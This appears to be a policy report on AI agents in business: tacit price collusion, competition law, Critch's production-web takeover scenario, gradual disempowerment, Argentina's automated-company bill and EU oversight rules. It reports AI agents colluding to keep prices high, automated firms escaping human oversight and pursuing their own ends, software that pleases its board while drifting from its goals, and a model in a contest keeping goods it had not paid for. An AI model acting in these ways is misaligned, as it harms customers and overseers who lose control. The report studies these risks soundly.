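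Different failures needed different fixes. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns of previously failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate to 95.3%, above the single agent's rate. A lead agent did help with the computing budget, where the problem was that nobody was setting priorities.

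Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may not have a lead agent. Appointing one for separate firms also means deciding whose goods matter most, as a joint freight planner must. The single agent in these experiments knew every user's needs, and if it acted for competing carriers, it would know enough to fix their prices.

### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but it does not forbid a seller from watching its rivals and responding. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, even if prices rise. If real companies had made the agreement to sell drinks for at least $2.15, they would have been fixing prices. Carriers A and B, which reached $1,300 without communicating, would probably have broken no law.

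Shared software can let competitors coordinate prices without communicating directly. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let landlords coordinate. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states also sued. They argued that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend prices to all of them.

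In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software would stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data if it was at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor would check compliance. The company did not admit wrongdoing. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less information, which suggests that limits on data can work.

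California and New York have also changed their laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids firms from using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices the method recommends. New York's narrower but stricter law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from using software that combines several owners' data to recommend rents.

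These measures deal mainly with shared software and pooled data. They would do little about two carriers whose separate agents had each learned that undercutting is unprofitable. California's definition might cover two carriers that rent the same language model and give it only public prices, but a court would still have to find an agreement or coercion.

Container shipping raises a different problem because the companies cooperate openly. In an alliance, several lines save money by carrying containers on one another's ships. Each line still sells its own space and sets its own prices, but the partners decide together how many ships will sail. If they cancel one of ten weekly sailings, they have 10% less space to sell, and freight rates may rise even though nobody has discussed them.

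For years, the European Union exempted groups of shipping lines that shared ships from its ban on anti-competitive agreements if their combined market share was no more than 30% and they did not fix prices. The European Commission let the exemption expire in April 2024 after concluding that it no longer helped smaller lines cooperate and compete with larger ones. Lines can still share ships, but they must now judge for themselves whether each arrangement complies with the general competition rules.

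That judgement would become harder if agents ran the alliance. A person who plans sailings can follow an instruction not to discuss them with the sales department. But if a company's agents share a memory, information about a partner's empty space could reach its pricing agent without anyone deciding to pass it on. The firms could keep the planning and pricing agents on separate systems and let a neutral trustee plan the sailings.

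### Watching prices across the market

An inspector at carrier A would find an agent with lawful instructions, no messages to B and a price that A was free to choose, and would find the same at B. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors also need to examine how each company has set up its agent. Even that might not be enough, because the same agent could compete with one rival and keep prices high with another.

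Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that respond to a rival's price cut by punishing it. But competitive sellers also match price cuts. A more revealing test would offer the agent a chance to undercut its rival. If rival B charges $1,300, agent A can earn an extra $100 this week by charging $1,200. An agent that repeatedly passes up such chances is probably trying to keep prices high, though it might have misjudged demand.

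Clark and Ershov also point out that an algorithm's pricing rules are written in its code, so authorities could ban the harmful ones. That works for conventional software but not for a language model, because it has no line of code that makes it punish a rival. The model's written reasoning may offer clues, but Keppo and colleagues argue that the only practical test at present is whether prices are too high.

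To apply that test, an authority needs prices and costs from the whole market. It could then compare routes where every carrier uses automated pricing with similar routes where only some do, as the petrol station study compared local markets. This takes time: the petrol software spread in 2017, and the study appeared in a journal in 2024. An authority that collected the data continuously could act sooner, but it would need to know which firms used which software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software in petrol retailing for this reason.

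The public German price data that allowed researchers to detect the higher margins also allowed the stations' software to monitor rivals. A freight regulator could avoid this by collecting prices confidentially and publishing only averages after a delay. Firms can also share information that steadies the supply chain without showing competitors their prices. In the Beer Game, suppliers benefited from knowing what customers were buying and didn't need to know what other suppliers charged.

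An authority that finds high prices but no agreement has few remedies. It can block a merger that would reduce the number of sellers, or ask lawmakers for new powers. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if stronger evidence emerged, companies that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. This would not help an authority that had found no violation.

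Large shippers could do some of the monitoring themselves, since they see bids from many carriers and can invite new carriers to bid. A small shipper that books a few loads a month sees too few prices to notice a pattern. The load-matching platform it uses may have enough data, but a platform that takes a percentage of each booking earns more when prices are high.

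## The production web, a scenario in which automated firms stop serving people

The production web is a fictional story that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to illustrate an argument about competition. In it, automated firms no longer need human customers. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells four versions of the story, all of which end in human extinction. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells it and adds freight companies to the web.

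### From management software to a closed loop

The scenario begins with software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and companies in nearly every industry adopt it. One company develops a version that does engineering work, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

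The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they prefer to trade with one another. A firm that can agree to a contract in a minute loses time whenever it deals with one whose managers need a week. Some companies insist on keeping human workers, but they can't match their rivals' prices, so they go out of business.

Automated companies in materials, construction, property, utilities and freight then form a closed loop with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. A mine, for instance, can buy its power, trucks and spare parts from other companies in the loop and sell them its metal. The loop still supplies people with cheap goods, but it could keep running without human involvement.

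Oversight fails gradually. Regulators cannot work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, and audits reveal little because nobody has kept records that a person can follow. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. Cheap goods also make it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed.

People already depend on the companies for basic needs by the time they agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals. In Critch and Russell's best case, people shut the companies down and then face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. In the worst case, people fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence. If the companies keep running, they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

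### An outcome that does not depend on who takes part

The argument behind the story has three main premises:

- Competition rewards companies that remove people from their decisions.
- Companies in the loop can buy from and sell to one another, so they no longer depend on human workers or customers.
- No company or country can slow down alone without falling behind.

If all three are true, competition gives the companies no reason to look after people. Critics of the scenario soon noticed that this alone does not mean the companies will harm anyone.

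Critch describes four versions of the scenario. Managers lose their jobs first in one, and engineers in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax theirs. In the fastest version, businesses that exist only as software start covering the Earth with factories in their second year.

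Critch calls the common pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if different people take the lead along the way. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If a regulator ordered one freight broker to replace its AI agents with staff, shippers could move to cheaper brokers, and agents would still handle most loads. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and creating ways for companies to cooperate, as well as giving individual AI systems strong preferences against displacing people.

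Researchers can test whether a process is robust in this sense by changing the participants. Wang and Saxena's headline crashes persisted with a mix of models, but the collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiments largely disappeared with five sellers. Nobody has run a similar test on a whole economy. One commenter on Critch's post doubted that competition is as relentless as the scenario requires, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to automation.

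### What current evidence supports

Companies gain from automating work. C.H. Robinson, for example, has moved more freight with fewer employees. But companies have been cautious about removing people from control. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of the deployed agents in a survey took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. In 16 of 20 case studies, agents followed a workflow that people had set out in advance. Among twelve companies, *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found no production use at the two highest of six levels of autonomy, and only one company had reached the level below.

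Models have improved quickly, so these findings may already understate what companies allow their agents to do. Companies limited their agents mainly to make them reliable, so competition currently favours some human control. That could change as agents make fewer mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that automated buyers favour automated sellers. Bansal and colleagues found that agents prefer the first reply they receive, and *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, still treats this as a problem a model must overcome before its other preferences can be measured. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models chose products and papers described by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often than human judges did, though those models are now old. A company loses money if its agent picks a poor offer because it came first or read well, so owners have reason to correct these habits. In Critch's story,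 by contrast, companies favour fast partners because speed is profitable, which would be much harder to correct.

*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) warns that factory decisions become hard to trace when several agents make them over different periods. But automated firms can leave better records than people do, such as the order data that regulators used to reconstruct the 2010 crash. Whether an auditor can follow what a company's agents did depends partly on whether the law requires such records.

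No existing group of companies comes close to running without human workers and customers. People still drive most trucks and buy the goods inside them. The idea that firms could form a closed loop without people remains conjecture, and such a loop would also have to build and repair its own robots, vehicles and computers.

A single company would plausibly struggle to slow down alone, but governments have slowed whole markets, for example through the trading pauses shared by American exchanges. Slowing a market is harder when only some countries adopt the rule, as in Critch's third version.

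People already depend on automated companies, as the stoppage at Jaguar Land Rover showed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that each gain in efficiency deepens this dependence, until switching off AI would be as disruptive as switching off the power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, however, that people can depend on AI without losing control of it. They routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. They lose control permanently only if they also lose every realistic way of getting it back.

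### Would a company that served its owners join the web?

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what the people they serve want. In the comments on Critch's post, he pointed out that a company whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also be fully automated. It would join the same trades and produce just as efficiently, then give the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against their interests. If food or oxygen ran short, its software should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

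Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without consulting it. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all companies to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch cited competition law as one obstacle to an agreement between companies. Tacit coordination would be difficult too, because a company cannot easily see when a rival's board stops checking its software.

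Critch also argued that almost perfect alignment may not be enough. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the board wanted and the losses multiplied, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. These figures hold only if errors never cancel out and nobody corrects them. A board that reviewed results once a year could catch a large drift if it could tell what the company was doing.

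Christiano did not accept that the software in this example was nearly aligned. A system that keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want is, in his view, a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that looking after people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Imagine that everyone reinvests 99% of their income except one owner, who reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the owner's share shrinks to

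10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of its original size, a fall of about 31%.

Critch thought that ignoring human values would bring a larger advantage early on. A group that put efficiency first could make its country richer without alarming regulators, and other countries would then copy it. Christiano asked why that group should outcompete people who cared about human welfare but invested just as shrewdly, and he found Critch's answers unconvincing. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, said that a handful of powerful governments already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger in time. Critch still personally estimated the chance of extinction through such a race at 10% or more.

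Christiano's objection shows that automation and competition are not enough to turn a company against its owners. The software must also fail to do what the owners want, and the owners must be unable to take back control. Critch replies that owners might accept such software because each fears falling behind, but this does not explain why they would keep accepting it once they could see the damage. Christiano's objection covers only harm to owners, though. A company can serve its shareholders well and still harm everyone else, as carriers do when they keep prices high.

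Experiments by Paliskara and colleagues give each side some support. Separate agents did worse, which fits Critch's concern, but a shared rule could close the gap. When the researchers told the same Claude Opus 5 agents which software changes the release manager considered most important, the value of the changes they completed rose from 81% to roughly 97% of the best possible. But thousands of companies are far harder to organise than four users with a release manager, and they would first have to agree on what mattered most.

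### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and government. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need their work. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and labour has a practical reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI systems did the work, that reason would weaken, even if nobody set out to take power from the public.

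If people lost influence in one area, they could lose it in others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politics, making it harder for voters to restrain them. People might become richer while losing influence over where society was heading. In a more extreme outcome, they might be unable to afford food and housing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the trend, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy, and limiting AI's influence through taxes and regulation. As with Critch's board meetings, anyone who adopts such limits alone may fall behind.

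In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson disputes the economic argument. People would stop earning wages, he says, but some would still own the companies and receive the profits. If AI systems earned income, governments could tax it. Davidson expects automation to concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, but not to disempower everyone. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, and truthful AI could warn them that they were about to lose control. If alignment were solved, he guesses, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

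Davidson also made the strongest opposing case he could. In it, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and customers prefer systems that flatter them to ones that tell them unwelcome truths. People gradually accept that AI systems spend most of the world's resources on purposes of their own. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

Davidson's main argument depends on shareholders keeping control of their companies. To do that, they must be able to find out what a company is doing and replace whoever runs it, and they would struggle to do either if Critch were right about audits. Organisations also deploy most AI systems, so even a perfectly obedient system may serve people only as well as its organisation does. The outcome Davidson considers more likely would offer little reassurance to people who live on wages and own no shares.

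Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe how each loss of control leads to the next, but not how people might notice, organise and reverse the trend. He argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. This makes a smooth loss of control less plausible, but the alternative may not be peaceful. In Critch's third version, people do resist by asking their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments see no way to do it without a civil war.

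### When checking costs more than doing the work

Critch's boards stop checking because meetings take time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this into an economic argument. As AI makes work cheaper, human checking becomes the scarce resource, because the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result depends on people's time and experience. They divide work into four zones:

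| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a company can profit from using unchecked AI even when society as a whole loses. For example, a freight company's agent might make a serious mistake on one load in 100. Each mistake costs $4,000, of which the company pays $1,000 and other firms pay the rest. A person could catch every mistake by checking every load, at a cost of $15 per load.

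| Average cost per load | To the company | To other firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every load checked | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| No loads checked | $10 | $30 | $40 |

The company saves $5 a load by not checking, but this costs others $30. If the law made it pay for all the damage, skipping the checks would cost it $40 a load, so it would have reason to keep them. Catalini and colleagues recommend such liability rules and public investment in verification tools. Without these measures, they expect a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people have less and less control over what it is for.

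A company can check a sample of its loads instead of all of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake that affects one load in 100, it needs to inspect about 300 loads. For a mistake that affects one load in 100,000, it needs to inspect about 300,000. Sampling can therefore find common faults with few inspections, but it is a poor way to find rare disasters. Using a second AI system as the checker may not help much, because both systems can miss the same mistakes.

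There could also be fewer people qualified to check automated work. Junior employees learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so companies that automate it train fewer of the experts they will need later. These employees would never acquire the skills that Bainbridge worried experienced operators would lose.

The model is theoretical, and its central assumption could prove wrong, because better tools might make checking cheaper as quickly as AI makes work cheaper. Still, it describes a more ordinary way that Critch's scenario could come about, in which companies stop checking because each check costs them more than it saves.

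### A more hopeful history of automated companies

In *Looking back from 2041* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt imagines a future in which companies automate just as thoroughly but people keep much more control. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Automated management then spreads, and many slower companies go out of business, as in Critch's story. But nearly every country still requires human directors, and regulators break up the largest monopolies. After a series of scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make the providers of management software liable when their services help a company break the law. On average, automated companies cause less harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run companies they replaced.

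Cotton-Barratt does not present this as a prediction, and his imagined world still has serious problems. Small providers sell unrestricted software to companies that want to break the law, and go bankrupt if their clients are caught. In some countries, almost every company uses the same management software, so one fault could cause errors everywhere. Many human directors leave most or all of their work to AI systems, so a law requiring a person on the board may achieve very little.

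Competition is just as harsh in this history as in the production web, but governments impose rules on every company at once, so a careful company does not have to fall behind. Governments also have more time, since automation takes well over a decade instead of a few years. Estonia uses automated regulators to keep pace with the companies. Catalini and colleagues' argument applies to these regulators too, because somebody would have to check their software.

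## Argentina's bill for companies without people, and Europe's duty of human oversight

In Cotton-Barratt's imagined history, nearly every country still requires human directors after companies automate. Real governments have begun to take different approaches. In May 2026, Argentina's government proposed a type of company that needs no staff. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of certain AI systems, no matter which company uses them.

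### What the Argentine bill requires

The Argentine government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) would replace a companies law in force since 1972. Its Article 14 defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its ordinary operation. Such a company would have to declare this in its articles of association and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

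A government official gave this example in elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. Someone builds an algorithm that writes news articles, and a newspaper hires it as a company. If an article causes harm, the algorithm's company pays from its own assets.

The draft does not remove people entirely, although President Javier Milei calls this a "non-human corporation". According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), AI agents could own a company that has no shareholders. The draft does not go that far. Every company needs at least one member that is a person in law, which a program is not. Another company can be that member, so an automated company might have no human among its direct shareholders.

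The draft also puts people or companies, not programs, in charge of management. If a company serves as a director, it must name one human to do the job permanently. Yet iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* cites University of Buenos Aires researchers who read the version sent to the Senate as allowing AI agents on boards. Article 2 may explain the disagreement. It lets a company replace most of the law's rules in its articles of association, and it treats a rule as replaceable when in doubt. A founder could argue that the rule on directors is replaceable.

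The draft's other new type is the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which software called a protocol sets the rules and carries out many decisions. A DAO needs a promoter to set it up and at least one human legal representative, and it must link every share to an identified owner. The head of the companies regulator, Alejandro Ramírez, told senators that DAOs now operating anonymously would remain outside the law, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026).

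| Who | What they answer for under the draft |
|---|---|
| Automated company or DAO | Harm its software causes, up to the value of its assets |
| Shareholders | The money they promised to invest, unless a court finds that they used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights |
| Directors | Harm caused by their own negligence or intent |
| DAO's promoter | The obligations of setting it up, without limit, until registration |
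| DAO's legal representative | Intentional harm, abuse of power, and breaches of the law, the DAO's rules or its instructions |

Directors who use AI still have to configure it and supervise its results. But they are required only to take proper care, and they are not liable for informed business decisions made in good faith. The draft bill does not explain how a director should supervise an agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day.

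Article 14 also doesn't require insurance, and the owners choose how much capital the company has. Suppose an automated carrier leases its trucks and keeps $50,000 in the bank. If its agent ruins $2 million worth of vaccines and no director was negligent, the vaccines' owner can recover at most $50,000. Catalini and colleagues wanted to make checking worth the cost by having companies pay for all the damage they cause, but this fails when a company has too little money to pay.

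A supplier would struggle to spot the problem in advance. The public register would show the company's members and directors for free, but no accounts or other financial information.

For a DAO, the register would also identify the protocol, and the DAO would have 30 days to report replacing it. Inspectors would need a court order to examine parts protected as trade secrets. El Destape's *Empresas sin empleados, dueños invisibles y justicia offshore*, a highly critical article, warns that this secrecy would stop the state from checking whether an automated company's AI is designed to break the law. The restriction appears only in the rules for DAOs, and a judge can lift it, though perhaps not quickly enough in an emergency. The article also reports that the technology entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman proposed an emergency off switch, which the government left out.

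### Milei's case and Harari's objection

Milei argued in the *Financial Times* on 4 June 2026 that AI systems acting on their own judgement in unpredictable conditions cannot exist without limited liability. His deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, helped him set out the argument, which PYMNTS summarises in *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Milei compared the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cited a 2023 American case in which a court found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which would leave its members without limited liability.

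The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied four days later that legal status would give non-human agents access to financial, economic and political systems. He argued that without a clearly accountable human, company law would have the gap in responsibility that it exists to prevent. He also pointed out that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

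In his published response, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), Milei argued that greater risks strengthen the case for legal personality, because victims need assets they can claim. He said the Dutch company did so much harm because the state had given it an army and the right to make treaties. An automated company would have neither, he argued, and a court could dissolve it.

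Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument. Harari had said that an AI might be reckless because nobody can send it to prison, but also that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death. Milei concluded that AI companies would probably take fewer risks than people do.

He is right that a registered company is easier to sue than an anonymous program. But the carrier with $50,000 loses the same amount whether it ruins $100,000 or $2 million worth of vaccines, so the threat of bankruptcy gives it no reason to avoid the larger loss. An agent struggling to stay solvent might also cheat. In the vending machine contest, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

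Harari's objection fits Milei's description of the bill better than the draft itself, which keeps directors responsible for their own negligence. The more serious gap is harm that exceeds the company's assets when no director has been negligent.

### Where the bill stands

Senators also worried about who would be responsible. C5N's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs* reports that more than 30 civil society groups asked them to remove both new types of company from the bill. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, promised changes to win over allied parties. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* reports that the new wording, which Sturzenegger helped write, would require identifiable humans to be responsible.

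In La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*, Bullrich proposes that the board include at least a legal person qualified to control automated systems. The draft already requires a company that serves as a director to name a human, so her proposal would add little except a test of competence. Making a named person pay for harm when the company cannot would be a much bigger change.

In late September, the bill was on standby in the Senate, according to Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026). It is not among the eleven items the government chose for Congress's extraordinary session in December, according to Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*. Both chambers may consider only the listed items in that session (El Litoral, *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira*, 2026), so the bill must wait until 2027 unless Milei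 adds it.

Meanwhile, the companies regulator has introduced parts of the wider reform by resolution. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) reports that companies can now use an electronic address as their official one and pursue several unrelated activities. The changes it describes do not include automated companies.

### When directors have little left to decide

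Bullrich's amendment assumes that a human director will have something useful to do. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that this will become less true as machines improve. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write rules for every situation. A manager told to buy materials at a fixed price, for example, could not benefit if the market price fell. Once machines can continuously calculate the best decision, that discretion loses much of its value. A director would then resemble a trustee who protects property, and the legal duties that govern business judgement would matter less. Owners might eventually leave even general monitoring to machines.

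Fagan acknowledges that no corporation has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances still change in ways nobody can foresee. He expects full automation only in certain areas. His example is a newsletter that software writes, sends out and charges for. If the record of its owner disappeared, the software could keep publishing and collecting money. It might also pay no tax, which would give it an advantage over competitors with known owners.

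Fagan would use old rules of property law to assign such software an owner. If someone can trace it to its creator, the creator would own it under accession, a rule that gives people property connected to something they already own. If nobody can trace it but it runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively, that person or company would own it, also by accession. If it runs on a large cloud provider's servers, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would become the owner. Where taking control costs more than the software is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

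These rules would give somebody a reason to take charge of an abandoned freight agent. But a reward for breaking into ownerless software could encourage attacks on software that has an owner. A new owner would also control only the agent's future actions, and people would be reluctant to take ownership if they had to pay for past harm.

To prevent the problem, Argentina's draft requires DAOs to keep their owners identifiable. It also makes permanent loss of access to the protocol a reason to dissolve a DAO, though dissolving the company would not necessarily stop the software.

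### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's own Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. Their makers must design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
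- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the company using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles come close to requiring meaningful oversight, but only of one system at a time.

They also cover little of the freight business. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also includes AI that dispatches emergency services and AI that assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. Software that orders stock, chooses carriers or books trucks is not on the list, even if the cargo is medicine. A warehouse might therefore need a human overseer for the agent that assigns its workers' tasks, but not for the one that decides whether a hospital gets its delivery.

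A second high-risk group is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts. Self-driving trucks mainly come under separate vehicle laws.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

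### Do required overseers catch errors?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and often fail to tell the two apart. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. Green proposes that an agency be required to show that using the algorithm is justified and provide evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

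Later experiments support his main point. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Training may not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore, as Article 14 would require. Those who received correct advice throughout scored 84.9% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

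The choice of overseer may matter more than financial rewards. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while financial rewards made no consistent difference. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A company could create the same problem by making a clerk fill in a long form for every booking they reject.

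None of these experiments involved freight, where some errors are easier to recognise. A clerk can see that an agent has booked ten trucks for three loads, whereas a biased hiring recommendation may look reasonable. But people can miss even obvious warnings, as happened with Knight's unread emails. A freight company could apply Green's proposal by slipping known mistakes into an overseer's normal work and counting how many the overseer catches.

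### Three lawful decisions and no medicine

Suppose three automated companies carry refrigerated medicines to a remote region, each for a different wholesaler. Their contracts let them leave with seven days' notice. When fuel prices jump, the route becomes unprofitable and all three agents give notice on the same morning. Each predicts from past experience that the other two carriers will take over its loads. The wholesalers need 14 days to arrange new trucks, so the region goes a week without deliveries. A patient runs out of insulin and ends up in hospital.

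Any one of the carriers could have delivered the urgent medicines if it had stayed. Each carrier's decision to leave was therefore a cause of the harm in the usual legal sense, because the patient would otherwise have had insulin. But no carrier broke its contract, and the patient had no contract with any of them.

Under the Argentine draft, an automated company is liable for harm that its AI agents cause. Article 14 does not mention negligence, so the patient could argue that there is no need to prove it. The carriers would reply that they had only used their right to leave, and Argentina's existing Civil and Commercial Code excuses harm done in the regular exercise of a right. If a court rejected that defence, the patient could probably claim the full amount from any of the three carriers, because the code generally allows this when several parties cause the same harm. If damages were $300,000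 and each carrier was worth $50,000, the patient would still receive only half.

The carriers' directors might be liable if they knew that the trucks carried essential medicines and never checked what would replace them. But a director who checked the agent's work would have seen a lawful notice on a route that was losing money.

In Europe, Article 14 would not require anyone to oversee these agents, since booking freight is not a high-risk use. If the carriers appointed overseers anyway, each would see the same unremarkable notice. A stop button would not help much either, because the patient needed a truck to keep running.

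The patient might have a claim under national negligence law but would have the same difficulty proving that any carrier was careless. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but formally withdrew it in October 2025.

The patient could also sue the agents' makers. A new EU product liability directive covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 and does not require an injured person to prove that the maker was negligent. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, which is difficult when it did what its owner wanted. But courts must consider how a product can be expected to interact with other products. The patient would have a stronger case if one vendor had sold all three carriers an agent that relied on competitors to stay.

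Each carrier could have withdrawn its notice before the harm occurred, but none knew about the other two. They could not safely have agreed among themselves who would serve the route, because competition law restricts such agreements. Each wholesaler knew its own carrier was leaving and would have had to look for a replacement, because EU medicines law requires distributors to ensure continued supplies within the limits of their responsibilities. The wholesalers would probably have competed for the same few refrigerated trucks.

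A health authority could have recognised the danger if it had received all three notices. Neither the AI Act nor the Argentine draft's rules on automated companies would require the carriers to send them. The draft also bars company registries from adding their own restrictions, so a duty to send the notices would have to come from health or transport law.

That law could require carriers of essential medicines to notify the authority before they leave a route. If too few carriers remained, the authority could order one to continue for two weeks and cover its losses. If the carrier still employed someone who could answer the telephone, seven days' notice would give an official enough time to read three notices and call.

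## An Australian framework for AI agents that cross company boundaries

In the medicines example, the three carriers needed an agreed place to send their notices before anything went wrong. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, set out the most developed proposal for such arrangements in an August 2026 report for the Australian government. The report offers companies a range of controls to choose from and makes no policy recommendations. Few companies yet connect their agents across company boundaries, so most of the evidence for the controls comes from experiments and from other industries.

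### How a company's reach shrinks

Reid and colleagues sort networks of agents into three tiers, according to the rules that bind every agent in the network.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | What one company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The company that runs all the agents | Inspect, change or stop any agent |
| Federated governance | The member companies together, or a platform owner | Control its own agents and rely on shared rules for the rest |
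| Open environment | Nobody | Restrict or withdraw its own agents |

A company can move to a different tier without noticing. Suppose a retailer builds an agent to answer people's questions about their orders. If a customer sends an agent to ask instead, the retailer is dealing with software it does not control, even though it has changed nothing.

Reid and colleagues place freight booking agents under federated governance. HappyRobot's agents, for example, negotiate rates and book trucks for companies including DHL and Ryder, though they still deal mostly with people on the carriers' side.

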